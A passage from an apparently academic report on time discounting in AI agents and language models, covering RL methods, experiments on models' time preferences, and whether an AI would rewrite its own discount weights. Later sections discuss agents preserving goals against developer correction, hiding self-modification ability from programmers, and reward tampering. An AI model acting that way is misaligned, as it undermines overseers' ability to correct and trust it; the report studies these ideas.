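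The approach often improved on Rainbow, a strong program of the time. Fedus and colleagues found that the improvement came from learning over several horizons, which helped whether or not the program then discounted hyperbolically. A plausible reason is that predicting rewards over both short and long periods helps the program represent the game better.

A more recent comparison supports the same conclusion. In *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026), Moghimi, Coache and Ku trained a program that learned with ten discount factors but chose its actions using only the one that gave future rewards the most weight. It scored higher than a program with a single discount factor in 30 of 50 Atari games, with a median improvement of 9.6 per cent.

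Moghimi and colleagues also object that the 2019 program was inconsistent. It combined its ten or so valuations with the same weights at every step, so its hyperbolic discounting started over each time. Its policy depended only on what was happening in the game, not on how much time had passed. Skalse and Abate prove that every task has a naive policy and a sophisticated policy of this kind, but that in some tasks no such policy can carry out the plan that was best at the start. A designer who adds hyperbolic discounting to a standard learner without letting it track elapsed time can therefore produce an inconsistent agent by accident.

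In 2022, Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl developed a theory of reinforcement learning for any discount function and pointed out the need for policies that depend on time. Moghimi and colleagues apply this to a program with several discount factors. After each step, the program adjusts the weights on its valuations using what is in effect Millner and Heal's rule for keeping a group consistent, with each valuation treated as a member of the group. The program therefore discounts by date, counting from the start of the game.

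The consistent program scored higher than the inconsistent one in 39 of 50 games, with a median improvement of 18 per cent. Some of this advantage came from having the time as an input. When Moghimi and colleagues gave the inconsistent program the same input but left its weights unchanged, the consistent program scored higher in 33 games and the median improvement fell to 8 per cent. They trained each program only three times per game, for a fifth of the usual number of frames, so the results for individual games are uncertain.

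The consistent program also becomes more patient as it plays, and the scores favour patience because they add up rewards without discounting them. It did score higher in 36 games than the program that always used the most patient discount factor, but that program had no clock, so the comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of consistency from the effects of patience and of knowing the time.

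Moghimi and colleagues say their method captures human-like preference reversals, but they use the term in a different sense from this report. In one of their tests, a simulated investor could pay for one goal halfway through a period and another at the end. When the later goal was worth twice as much, hyperbolic investors achieved the earlier one more often than exponential investors did. Steeper discounting could produce this result without any change of mind. Their investor follows the policy that was best at the start, so it can be impatient and violate stationarity, but it doesn't reverse its preferences as time passes.

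Ko and Huh use Pontryagin's maximum principle, a condition from control theory that the best course of action must satisfy, instead of Bellman equations. Their method simulates whole courses of action and uses the principle to improve them. They report that, on test problems with hyperbolic discounting and with discounting for the chance of survival, it was more accurate and stable than existing methods, some of which failed to converge on a solution.

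Such methods make it easier for designers to use a discount function that isn't exponential without accepting reversals. The extra training time can be small, since the program with ten discount factors took less than 5 per cent longer to train than one with a single factor. But Moghimi and colleagues' solution needs a starting date to count from. A game has an obvious one, but an AI that runs indefinitely and takes on new tasks may not. If it restarts the count with every task, it could rank the same two rewards differently depending on which task it started last.

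## What tests of language models show about their time preferences

Any attitude a language model has toward delay comes from its training, first to continue text and then to answer questions and carry out tasks. Developers don't write a discount function into it. To measure this attitude, researchers have mostly borrowed a method from experiments on people. They offer the model a hypothetical choice between a smaller sum of money soon and a larger sum later, vary the amounts and delays, and look for the point at which its choice switches.

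### Discount curves from choices about money

Early results suggested that models were less patient than people. In *LLM economicus?*, Ross, Kim and Lo (2024) asked models to choose between an immediate sum of $0 to $1,000 and $1,000 after a delay of one month to 50 years. They asked each question 100 times, looked for the immediate sum at which the model's choices split evenly, and fitted the hyperbola 1/(1+kt) to these sums.

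Six of the nine models failed a preliminary test, which required a model to prefer some money to none and to value the $1,000 less as the delay grew. The three that passed, including GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, all discounted more steeply than the people in earlier experiments. These models are now several generations old. Ross and colleagues fitted only a hyperbola, so they measured how steep the discounting was but did not test its shape.

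Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, compared how well exponential and hyperbolic discount curves fit models' choices. They offered models $1,000 now or an amount from $500 to $30,000 after a delay of 1 to 60 months. For each delay, they estimated the later amount that the model valued the same as $1,000 now, and divided $1,000 by that amount to get the discount weight. For example, if a model is indifferent between $1,000 now and $2,000 in two years, the weight for a 24-month delay is 0.5. A hyperbolic curve fitted GPT-4o's weights closely, while an exponential curve fitted them poorly. In larger models, the hyperbolic fit tended to be better and the exponential fit worse. The main analysis excluded models whose answers gave no consistent curve.

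They infer that larger models place considerable weight on the future. The shape of the discount curve alone doesn't support this, because the weight on a distant reward also depends on the discount rate, k. Hyperbolic discounting with k = 1 per month reduces a reward 60 months away to less than 2 per cent of its immediate value, whereas exponential discounting with δ = 0.99 per month reduces it to 55 per cent.

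### One model with two discount rates

More recent models can look very patient. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) gave models a 27-item questionnaire that psychologists use with people. Each item offers a sum today or a larger one later, and the answers yield a value of k per day. For ordinary people, k is 0.013, which makes $100 in 30 days worth $72 now. For Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, k was 0.0025, which makes the same $100 worth $93. For Qwen3-8B and the two commercial models, a Claude and a Gemini, k was 0.0016.

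Rios-Sialer and colleagues report that the models they tested discount the future 3 to 8 times less steeply than people do. The figure of 3 comes from a run in which they told Qwen3-4B to answer as a heroin patient. Without that role, the models' discount rates were 5 to 8 times lower than people's.

A follow-up test used the same 27 items but varied the later sum, up to 20 times the immediate one, to find the amount at which each choice switched. This reversed the result of the comparison with people.

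| Model | k from the questionnaire | Items with a switching point | Median k at those points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0025 | 26 of 27 | 0.018 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0016 | 8 of 27 | 0.057 |
| Qwen3-4B, writing out its reasoning | – | 10 of 27 | 0.037 |
| Qwen3-8B, writing out its reasoning | – | 12 of 27 | 0.046 |

Every median is above the human figure of 0.013, although the human figure comes from the questionnaire, not the new method. The medians also omit items with no switching point, some of which are extreme. When Qwen3-4B wrote out its reasoning, it preferred $31 today to $620 in a week. When the later amount was $85, it had mentioned "potential inflation" as a reason not to wait. In another run, playing the heroin patient, it wrote that it would prefer $14 today but then answered "later".

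Many models may have no discount function to measure. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, estimated how the length of the wait and the premium for waiting affected the chance that models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo3 families would choose the later sum. Anyone who discounts the future should want a larger premium for a longer wait, but most of the models did not show this pattern, and Qwen3-4B accepted smaller premiums as the wait grew. Qwen3-8B was the clearest exception. It required larger premiums for longer waits whether or not it reasoned first, though the size of the premiums differed between the two modes.

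Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, tested whether instructions could change a model's time preference. They gave 12 models a list of eight choices between a few cents sooner and a few cents later, and asked for the number of the first choice at which the model would switch to the later sum. Each answer implied a discount factor between 0.62 and 0.95, so the largest possible shift was 0.33. Only DeepSeek-reasoner and grok-3-mini shifted by close to that much when told to be future-oriented or present-oriented. Some models, including GPT-4o, became less patient when told to think of the future. Grok-3 gave the same answer on every trial, while the smaller Llama model's answers to the same question varied widely.

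### Deadlines and the order of the options

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also ran a simpler test on 30 models, with 960 prompts for each. The model chose between $20,000 in six months and a sum from $100,000 to $500,000 in ten years. Most prompts also stated a time horizon, the date at which the outcome would count. If the horizon is one, two or five years, only the $20,000 arrives in time.

The Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and a few other large commercial models chose the $20,000 in 95 to 100 per cent of these cases. Most of the small open models chose it less than half the time. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a later version of Qwen3-4B, chose it about 50 per cent of the time because it nearly always picked whichever option came first. Swapping the order of the options changed its answer in at least 94 per cent of the paired prompts.

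Rios-Sialer and colleagues attribute the Claude models' success to a rule of thumb, "under 10 years, take the short-term option", rather than to reasoning about the deadline. But with these two payment dates, both the rule and such reasoning give the correct answer, so the success can't show which one the models used. Their better evidence is that at horizons of 20 and 50 years, the smaller Claude models' answers began to depend on the order of the options.

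An exponential agent and a hyperbolic one should both refuse money that comes too late, so this test doesn't measure discounting, but it reveals a problem for studies that do. When the prompt gave no horizon, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the ten-year option 94 per cent of the time when it was listed second and 17 per cent when it was listed first. The average, 55 per cent, looks like near-indifference between the two sums. Mazeika and colleagues ask each question in both orders and combine the answers. This stops order from favouring either option, but it can produce an apparent indifference point when the model is only following the order.

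### Why the results disagree

The studies disagree partly because they differ in which models they excluded. Ross et al. and Mazeika et al. set aside models with disorderly answers, whereas Tak et al. reported them. The models that passed the screen could therefore have regular discount curves even if models in general do not. The trend with model size is also limited, since it describes only models that already behaved as if they had a discount curve.

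The form of the question matters at least as much. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's choices followed a smooth hyperbola, while Mazyaki and colleagues got numbers from it that were close to random. The first result combines many choices between sums that are often far apart. The second depends on a single number that the model had to reach by comparing eight pairs that differ by cents. Qwen3-4B looked patient or impatient depending on whether the later sum was fixed or varied.

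The range of delays can matter too, because a single k rarely fits short and long delays equally well. Fitting the hyperbola separately to the answers Thaler got for a month, a year and ten years gives k values of 0.33, 0.19 and 0.05 per month, a sevenfold fall. A model with the same k at every delay could therefore seem more patient than people over weeks and less patient over decades. This might help to reconcile the results of the questionnaire, which uses delays of months, with those of Ross and colleagues, who asked about delays of up to 50 years. But nobody can check this from their results, because the two studies used different models and different human comparisons.

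The models don't seem to base their choices on what money would earn elsewhere, since that would produce exponential discounting at a fixed interest rate. Even a k of 0.0025 per day, which looks patient, means a payment must be 91 per cent larger to be worth waiting a year for.

### Changing the preference from inside

If a model's answers shift with the wording, its developers might prefer to set its attitude to time directly. Rios-Sialer and colleagues tried this with Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each passing a long list of numbers, called activations, to the next. The researchers swapped activations between prompts with different time horizons and traced the model's choice mainly to the upper half of its layers.

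They then found a direction in the activations that separated short-term from long-term text, and added it while the model was running. At the most effective layer and the greatest strength they report, this multiplied the odds of a long-term completion over a short-term one by about 3.4. Adding the opposite direction made the model's open-ended advice focus more on urgent steps. In pilot runs, greater strengths made the text incoherent.

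Rios-Sialer and colleagues call this evidence suggestive. Another language model scored the open-ended answers, and nobody compared its scores with human ratings. Both measures also assess only how far-sighted a text sounds, so they don't show whether steering changes the model's discount rate or could remove a preference reversal.

### From a curve to a reversal

Suppose a model discounts hyperbolically with k = 0.0025 per day and can choose between $95 in a year and $100 thirty days after that. A year ahead, it values these at about $49.70 and $50.30, so it prefers to wait. If it still uses the same delay weights when the $95 falls due, it will value them at $95 and about $93 and take the $95. Its preference would reverse in the same way for any earlier sum between about $93 and $96. At the human k of 0.013, the range is about $72 to $94. How steeply a model discounts therefore affects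 how often its preferences could reverse.

The reversal depends on time invariance, which means the model uses the same delay weights a year later. A curve measured on one date can't show this, because Sozou's agent would produce the same curve on the first day and then keep to its plan.

A language model's answers are guaranteed to be time-invariant if its developers leave it unchanged, every question starts a new conversation, and the prompt mentions delays but no dates. The model then receives the same text whether someone asks this year or next, so the probability of each answer stays the same. By Halevy's theorem, if its answers aren't stationary, they can't be time-consistent either. A user who asked such a model for advice a year before a decision, and again on the day, could get opposite recommendations.

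In this case, questions asked on a single day are enough to detect the inconsistency. Tak and colleagues come close to doing this. They offer the same pairs of sums, such as $20 and $25, at 0 and 14 days, at 14 and 28 days, and at 28 and 42 days. A model that takes $20 today over $25 on day 14, but prefers $25 on day 42 to $20 on day 28, is not stationary. But the formula they fitted contains only the premium and the gap between the payments, so it gives the same result for all three versions. Mazeika and colleagues, Ross and colleagues, and the questionnaire always make the smaller sum available now. To predict a reversal from their results, we have to assume that the model values two delayed sums as its discount curve implies, and doesn't just respond to the word "today".

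### A direct test

Time invariance is no longer guaranteed once a model knows the date, remembers earlier conversations or works on a long task. At least one of these will usually be true of an AI that makes plans, so a test has to give it the same choice at different times. None of the experiments described above offers the same pair of rewards again when the earlier one is due.

An experimenter could first measure a model's switching points and use them to choose pairs that should produce a reversal, such as $95 and $100 in the example, since a badly chosen pair would show nothing. The experimenter would offer the pair a year before the $95 fell due and again on the day it did, keeping the sums, calendar dates and wording the same. On the first day, the model would also choose between $95 immediately and $100 thirty days later. Comparing that answer with its choice a year later would show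 whether its patience had changed in the meantime, as happened with many of Halevy's students.

A single answer to each offer would not be enough to show that a model's preference had changed. If a model has a 90 per cent chance of picking the later sum each time it is asked, two of its answers will differ 18 per cent of the time even though its preference is the same. The experimenter would need to repeat each question, with the options in both orders, and compare how often the model picks the later sum. The model's version must also stay fixed, because an update between the two offers could change its preferences for reasons unrelated to the passing of time.

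The experimenter must also decide what the model may remember. If it starts afresh and learns only the current date, the second offer tests its preference at that date. If it can read its earlier choice, it may repeat that choice, as a resolute agent would, to stay consistent with the text. Running both versions would show whether a repeated choice comes from the model's current preference or from reading its earlier answer. Telling the model that a year has passed would be quicker than waiting, but would test how it responds to a described date, which may differ from how it responds after a year of real events.

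For an agent that acts over many steps, the test could resemble Lamont and colleagues' simulation, in which small immediate rewards compete with a longer job, except that the agent would write down its plan at every step. Language models can also abandon a plan because they forget it or make an error, so the plan and the payoffs should stay visible to the agent throughout. As a control, some tasks could delay the small reward too. If the agent departs from its plans just as often in those tasks, it is probably not responding to immediacy.

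The experimenter could also offer the agent a way to lock in the longer job for a small fee. Only an agent that foresees its own reversal has a reason to pay. Rios-Sialer and colleagues leave multi-turn tests and tests of agents to future work.

### Whether the model has a later self

When researchers question a model in separate conversations, it starts the second with no memory, money or plan from the first. If the model recommends waiting in one and taking the $95 in the other, its answers conflict, but no earlier self loses anything. Hedden's advice to treat one's later selves like other people fits this case better than it fits any human.

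When an agent has notes, a budget or an unfinished task, what it does now limits what it can do later. Its early work can be wasted if the project is later abandoned, whether or not it counts as the same individual throughout. Effort can also be wasted when a user follows a model's advice in January and gets conflicting advice in March. In that case, the user links the two conversations and bears the loss.

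Mazeika and colleagues come closest to asking models about their later selves. They described futures in which a model's preference between two outcomes had flipped, and measured how the model rated those futures. Larger models had a stronger tendency to give lower ratings to flips that would overturn strong preferences. This shows a model's present attitude to a described change, but not whether its preferences change as time passes. Mazeika and colleagues note that it doesn't show models actively resisting such changes either.

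### Its own preference or an imitation

A model might also discount hyperbolically because it learned from the writing of people, who discount that way themselves. Larger models are generally better at reproducing patterns in text, so we would expect imitation to produce the trend with size that Mazeika and colleagues found. The low questionnaire rates suggest that models aren't simply copying human answers, but a model could be imitating financial advice instead. Qwen3-4B's written reasons, about liquidity and opportunity cost, read like standard financial advice.

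The effect of assigned roles supports this interpretation. DeepSeek-reasoner and grok-3-mini favoured later sums when told to be a finance minister and sooner ones when told to imagine a national disaster. Real heroin patients discount about twice as steeply as other people, but when Qwen3-8B played one and wrote out its reasoning, it chose the later sum on 22 of the 27 items and mentioned recovery and self-control. It once chose to wait 117 days for the same $54 it could have had immediately. It seems to have drawn on what people write about recovering from addiction rather than on how patients choose.

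Mazeika and colleagues found some evidence that models' stated preferences guide other behaviour. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the outcome they had rated highest more than 60 per cent of the time. But those questions did not test delayed rewards, and a model playing a consistent character would produce the same result.

An agent that acts on an imitated preference can still reverse its choices, and the losses would be just as real. But the preference may disappear when the agent is given another role, so a developer would have to test for reversals in the agent's intended role and type of task.

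## Whether an AI would rewrite its own discounting

People whose preferences reverse over time can usually only plan around the reversals, but a program that can edit its own code could change the preferences. Miller and Yampolskiy know of no earlier model of an agent that makes its preferences consistent in this way. They think economists overlooked the possibility because people have so little power to change what they want.

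According to a well-known argument, such a program would leave its preferences alone. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Omohundro argues that almost every advanced AI will protect its utility function from modification. An agent judges each possible action, including editing its utility function, by the function it has now. After the edit it would work towards something else, so the edit normally looks bad by its current function. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a transcript of his talk on the paper, he gives the example of a malicious arsonist changing an agent that loves books into one that wants to burn them, which the original agent would consider one of the worst possible changes.

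### Later selves as rivals

Omohundro's argument assumes that an agent will keep wanting the same things if it leaves its utility function alone. This isn't true of the hyperbolic agent, whose formula ranks the 16 and the 30 differently on Monday and Tuesday. The agent has to change the formula to preserve Monday's ranking, so the usual reason for protecting a utility function, to keep wanting the same things, gives this agent a reason to edit its own.

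Miller and Yampolskiy reach the same conclusion from an exception that Omohundro allowed. He thought an agent might change its utility function to influence an opponent, for example by adding a desire for revenge and letting the opponent see it. Miller and Yampolskiy extend this to any change that improves how other agents behave, and argue that an agent whose preferences reverse would regard its later selves as, in some sense, other agents.

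The comparison with opponents is only partly right. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, say that such changes will usually benefit an agent only if other agents can at least partly observe its utility function. A desire for revenge, for example, deters only those who know about it. But Tuesday's self doesn't have to observe anything, because the edit replaces its preferences instead of influencing its behaviour. A reversing agent could therefore gain from the edit even if no other agents existed.

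Miller and colleagues also discuss why an agent would adopt a new utility function that leads to better behaviour by the old one's standard, when it could keep the old function and just behave that way. In their cases, the agent would make the change because other agents respond to the change itself. The hyperbolic agent would make it because Monday's self can't act on Tuesday, and Tuesday's self won't do what Monday's self wants.

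Two formal versions of Omohundro's argument seem to conflict with this conclusion. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) prove that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if an agent foresees the effects of its modifications and evaluates the future by its current utility function. They describe a chess program that finds a bug through which it can set its own utility to the maximum. If the program evaluated the future by its future utility function, it would exploit the bug and stop trying to win at chess.

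A sophisticated hyperbolic agent satisfies both of Everitt and colleagues' conditions and would still edit itself. Their theorem doesn't rule this out because it assumes a constant discount factor, under which an agent that doesn't edit itself will agree with its later selves.

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, also argues that agents won't choose to modify their utility functions, under some usual assumptions. His framework allows any delay-based weights with a finite sum, including many that cause reversals. But his agent values a plan by assuming that each later action will be the best one by its present weights. If those weights aren't exponential, the agent is naive. It expects to wait for the 30, so it doesn't foresee a reversal and has no reason to prevent one. Naive agents that put off a task forever are therefore also the least likely to change their own discounting.

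Omohundro's talk suggests a further motive for an agent that does foresee them. Competition only penalises weaknesses that somebody is already exploiting, but an AI that examines its own design can look for undiscovered weaknesses and remove them if that doesn't take too many resources. Trades like those that left Alice with 50 units a day instead of 60 would give it a reason to do so, whether or not her preferences were irrational.

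### The repair

Miller and Yampolskiy's agent replaces its weights of 1/(1+t) with 1/(1+t+m), where m is the number of periods since it made the change. The table applies this to the choice between 16 on Tuesday and 30 on Wednesday.

| When the agent makes the change | On Monday (16 against 30) | On Tuesday (16 against 30) | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 8 against 10 | 16 against 15 | Takes the 16 |
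| On Monday | 8 against 10 | 8 against 10 | Waits for the 30 |
| On Tuesday | 8 against 10 | 16 against 15 | Takes the 16 |

If the agent makes the change on Monday, then on Tuesday m is 1. The immediate reward of 16 counts for 16/(1+0+1) = 8, and the reward of 30, which is a day away, counts for 30/(1+1+1) = 10. Each day, t falls by one and m rises by one, so the weight on a given reward stays the same and now depends on the reward's date instead of its delay.

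Multiplying all the repaired weights by 1 + m gives (1+m)/(1+m+t) and doesn't affect any choice. These are the weights of Sozou's agent, with k = 1, after it has survived m days of an unknown hazard, so the two agents make the same choices. Sozou's agent is patient because it has learned from surviving, while the repaired agent is patient only because it still counts from Monday. If evidence of a new danger appeared, Sozou's agent would revise its weights, but the repaired agent would have to account for the danger in the probabilities it gives to outcomes instead.

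Unlike an ordinary commitment, such as cancelling a film coupon in week 3, the repair also covers choices that the earlier self did not foresee. On Tuesday the agent prefers to wait, so it does not have to act against its preferences as a resolute agent does. But the repaired weights still have an infinite sum, so the problem of infinite totals remains.

### Whose weights the agent keeps

The last row of the table shows why the date of the change matters. An agent that rewrites its discounting on Tuesday becomes consistent, but it keeps Tuesday's weights and takes the 16. The agent's self on each day would prefer the change to happen that day.

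An agent that rewrites its own discounting favors the self that makes the change. If the agent with 110 to spend over three days repaired itself on Monday, its impatience would still lead it to spend 60 that day, but its later selves would be patient and keep to Monday's plan. If it waited until Tuesday, Tuesday's self would overspend as before. Monday's self gets to set the plan because it comes first, not because it is a better judge of how to divide the money than Tuesday's self. Later selves would agree with the plan, but this is weak evidence that the plan is right, because the edit produced their agreement.

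In their discussion of relativity, Miller and Yampolskiy say the repair makes preferences depend on the time since the AGI's creation, but their formula counts from when the repair is made. The two are the same only if the agent edits itself on its first day. If an older agent counted from its creation, its later selves would be more patient than it now wants them to be.

The agent grows more patient even if it measures time from the date of the change. On that date, an immediate reward would lose half its value if it were delayed by a day. After 99 days, the same delay would preserve 100/101 of the value, or about 99 per cent. The delay that halves an immediate reward's value m days after the change is always 1 + m days, which is 100 days when m = 99 and about ten years after a decade.

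The first self wanted this. On Monday, the agent already gives a reward 100 days away 100/101 of the weight it gives to one 99 days away, so it wants its later selves to be patient about such one-day waits. Without the repair, they wouldn't be.

Some researchers consider a growing horizon desirable. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* recommends weights of 1/k², where k is the agent's age, partly because the designer then doesn't have to choose an arbitrary time scale. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* suggests that people show a similar pattern, in that someone aged k years seldom plans more than about k years ahead. But the change could surprise anyone who relies on a repaired AI. If they tested its patience in its first week, they would badly underestimate how much it would give up for distant rewards a few years later, even if nobody had edited it since.

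Once the agent is consistent, its discounting gives it no reason to edit itself again, but it may have other reasons. Miller and colleagues imagine an AGI that wants only paperclips and changes its utility function to give half the weight to thumbtacks, in order to secure an alliance with a second AGI. A third AGI, which loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, then threatens both allies. They agree to adopt its preferences, because under their new utility function the extra thumbtacks outweigh the lost paperclips. The first AGI approved both changes but ends up opposed to its original goal. Miller and colleagues suggest that it could have prevented this by including in the first change a strong aversion to any later change that its original function would reject. An agent whose preferences would otherwise reverse could protect Monday's weights in the same way.

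### Whether an agent can prefer its future preferences

Miller and Yampolskiy argue that an agent can't be content to let its later self choose differently. Its utility function already includes the weights it gives to different dates. If it were content with a division of rewards that was worse by those weights, they would not really be its weights. If it preferred its future preferences, they would already be its current preferences, so it wouldn't be inconsistent.

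This is correct if the agent cares only about dated rewards. But agents can also have preferences about their preferences, which philosophers call second-order preferences. Suppose Monday's self would like each later self to make its own decisions, and values this at 3. If it repairs itself, it can expect the reward of 30, which it values at 10. If it doesn't, it can expect the reward of 16, which it values at 8, and letting Tuesday's self decide adds 3. That total of 11 is higher, so it doesn't repair itself.

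This agent hasn't adopted its Tuesday preferences. If it had to make the final choice on Monday, it would still pick the 30. Similarly, parents can want a grown child to choose her own career without sharing her taste in careers.

Miller and Yampolskiy could reply that the 3 belongs in the agent's utility function, so the agent is still doing what it most prefers. That is true, but their claim is then only that an agent prefers whatever it prefers overall, and we can't use it to predict whether the agent will make the repair. Omohundro recognised that a utility function can refer to itself. His example is an agent whose utility is the total time for which its stored utility function has the value zero. He doubts anyone would want to build such an agent, but a wish to let later selves decide is much less strange.

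An agent may also dislike its current discount weights. A smoker can want a cigarette and wish that he didn't, and an impatient agent could wish to be patient. It might replace its hyperbolic weights with exponential ones, or stop discounting altogether, adopting preferences that none of its selves had. We should therefore expect Miller and Yampolskiy's repair from an agent with no attitude to its own weights, but less reliably from an AI that learned its values from people, who often have such attitudes.

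*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* challenges Omohundro's argument more directly by denying that rational agents must tend to preserve their goals. An agent that gives up a goal becomes worse at achieving it, but by then it no longer has that goal, so it isn't neglecting anything it wants. By this reasoning, Tuesday's self does nothing wrong when it takes the 16. Monday's self seems to be in a different position, because it still wants the 30 and knows that its preference will change unless it acts. If the repair is free, its dated rewards give it no reason to refuse.

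### Reasons to leave the discounting alone

Miller and Yampolskiy give six reasons why an AGI might not correct its own discounting, at least initially. The simplest is that it may be unable to, perhaps because its creators believed its utility function was right and prevented it from changing it. Such a safeguard would also preserve the preference reversals that the discounting formula causes. Omohundro doubts that such barriers would hold against a capable system, which could, for example, build another program to do the calculations it was forbidden to do itself.

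The agent might also dislike modifying itself, even when this would help it achieve its other goals. Designers could give it this dislike deliberately. But Everitt and colleagues point out that some self-modifications are useful, such as those that make a program faster without changing what it does, and that it may be hard to write a utility function that permits only these.

Miller and Yampolskiy also compare the agent to someone who is drawn to very charitable people, although such people tend to neglect their families. This person might not want to stop minding neglect, because that would change too much about who they are. The analogy isn't very close, because the person has two desires that conflict at the same time, and removing either would be a loss. The hyperbolic agent can keep all its tastes and change only how it discounts the future.

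If the agent can easily control its later selves by other means, it doesn't need the repair. Miller and Yampolskiy suggest that it could make a later self less intelligent, or restrict or corrupt its information. The later self might then follow the original plan because it knows its predecessor was better at making decisions. Suppose Tuesday's self has been weakened so much that, if it abandons the plan and tries to take the 16, it has a one in ten chance of ending up with nothing. Abandoning the plan is then worth 14.4, less than the 15 it gets from waiting, so it waits.

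This is a crude way to get the 30, because the weakened self is also worse at everything else. Miller and Yampolskiy note that the method fails if the earlier self can't foresee the situations its instructions would have to cover. Repairing the weights avoids both problems, so an agent that could do either would normally choose the repair.

An agent might also postpone the change to avoid revealing to its programmers that it can modify itself.

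The change could also take valuable time. Miller and Yampolskiy imagine an AGI that becomes powerful very quickly and is about to spread through the universe. Because the universe is expanding, even a few nanoseconds of delay would put some resources permanently out of its reach, so it might spread first and repair itself later.

Waiting can be sensible even when less is at stake. Suppose the agent loses 1 unit of utility on the day it makes the change, and the first choice the change would affect is between 16 on day 10 and 30 on day 11. On day 0, the agent counts that loss as 1 if it makes the change immediately, but as only 1/10 if it makes the change on day 9. A sophisticated agent can safely wait, because it knows that on day 9 it will value the 30 at 10 and the 16 at 8, and will accept a loss of 1 to gain 2.

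The disadvantage is that the agent will then keep its day 9 weights. If the later reward is 20 instead of 30, the day 0 self prefers to wait for it, valuing the 20 at 1.67 and the 16 at 1.45. The day 9 self values the 16 at 8 and the 20 at 6.67, so it won't make a change to secure the 20. The day 0 self therefore gives up some of what it wanted from the repair by postponing it.

Miller and Yampolskiy's list omits the risk of a faulty edit. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) study agents that discount exponentially and whose choices can fall short of the best by a small amount, ε. They show that after t steps of possible self-modification, the agent's future value can fall, in the worst case, by roughly ε/δᵗ⁻¹, until it reaches zero. With a discount factor δ of 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the loss could reach the maximum possible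 value of 10 by step 67.

The loss can grow this much because the agent discounts later damage, so an edit that will eventually ruin it may look like a tiny mistake today. The danger should grow more slowly for a hyperbolic agent. It weights a loss on day 99 by 1/100, so an error of 0.01 today corresponds to a loss of 1 on that day. Tětek and colleagues also find that an agent with the wrong discount factor does not deteriorate over time if it always chooses perfectly by that factor. Careless editing may therefore be more dangerous than imperfect discount weights for an agent considering the repair.

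### Copies whose clocks disagree

The last of the six reasons comes from relativity. To use the repaired weights, an agent must know how much time has passed since the change. But a clock runs slower when it moves very fast or sits in strong gravity, so there is no single correct value for that time.

Miller and Yampolskiy imagine an AGI that sends a copy of itself to explore another solar system. Suppose both make the change when the copy leaves, and measure t and m in years. The copy travels out and back at 0.8 of the speed of light and returns when the original is ten years older. Its clock has run at √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 of the original's rate, so the copy has aged six years. Someone then offers each 90 now or 100 in a year.

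| | Years since the change (m) | Share of value kept over a year's wait | Value of the 100, compared with 90 now | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 11/12 | 91.7 | Waits for the 100 |
| Travelling copy | 6 | 7/8 | 87.5 | Takes the 90 |

Each is still following its plan, using the weights it chose at departure and measuring time by its own clock. If neither had made the change, both would value the 100 at 50 and take the 90. The change removed the conflict between each agent and its later selves but created one between the two copies. If both discounted exponentially with the same δ, they would agree when the copy returned, because a year's wait would always reduce a reward's value by the same proportion.

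The copies could avoid the conflict by agreeing to use the original's clock. The traveller can work out what that clock shows from its own speed, so both would set m to 10 and wait. Relativity rules out an absolute measure of elapsed time, but the copies need only an agreed one. The agent must therefore choose a clock when it makes the change, but this doesn't seem to be a serious reason against making it.

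The choice of clock also matters for an agent that tries to bind its later selves without repairing them. Miller and Yampolskiy point out that a later self could change how much time passes for it by traveling near the speed of light or close to a black hole. If an earlier self locked a reward away for ten years by a clock at home, an impatient later self could make the same trip as the copy and wait only six years by its own clock. A repaired agent has no motive to do this, because it agrees with its earlier self.

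At lower speeds the effect is tiny. A copy that travelled at 1 per cent of the speed of light for ten years would return about four hours younger than the original. But two copies of a program can disagree in the same way even if neither travels. If each counts only the time it has been running, and an operator pauses one of them for four of the ten years, the paused copy will take the 90 while the other waits for the 100.

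## Designing an AI whose objective changes over time

Miller and Yampolskiy advise choosing time-consistent preferences because of the alignment problem. They expect the main challenge to be aligning an AGI's values with what people need and want, and a time-inconsistent AGI isn't aligned even with its own later self. They claim only that consistency would "somewhat simplify the alignment problem".

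Developers may need to change an AI's preferences even if those preferences are consistent over time. Hudson (2025) gives three reasons in *Corrigibility Transformation*: the developers may have specified the wrong goal, the AI may have learned the right goal badly, or people may later want something else. By Omohundro's argument, an agent that foresees a correction has a reason to prevent it, even if it discounts the future exponentially. According to Hudson, there is growing evidence that current language models sometimes act to protect their goals from change.

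### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, study agents whose users can update their reward function. In their main example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a small grid, and its users want diamonds in a goal area. At every step the agent receives

(diamond setting × diamonds in the goal area) + (rock setting × rocks in the goal area),

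where each setting is either +1 or −1. The settings start out wrong, at −1 for diamonds and +1 for rocks. If the agent crosses the user's square, the user corrects both. The agent can also reverse a setting itself by stepping on a special square, which represents tampering with the program that calculates its reward.

Everitt and colleagues compare three ways of planning. Let R(S, Θ) be the reward that settings Θ give to a state S. At time k, a standard agent maximises the sum of R(Sₜ, Θₜ) over later times t, which is the reward it will receive under the settings in force at each time. The other two agents maximise the sum of R(Sₜ, Θₖ), so they judge the whole future by their present settings. The TI-considering agent (TI stands for time inconsistency) predicts that its later selves will follow the settings they have by then, while the TI-ignoring agent plans as if they will follow the present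 ones.

Suppose the agent has 20 steps (all numbers here are invented). If it crosses the user's square, it can have one piece in the goal area from step 4. If it walks round the user, it can have one piece there from step 6. If it walks round the user and also changes the diamond setting to +1, it can have a rock and a diamond there from step 10. The last three columns show what each agent expects to gain.

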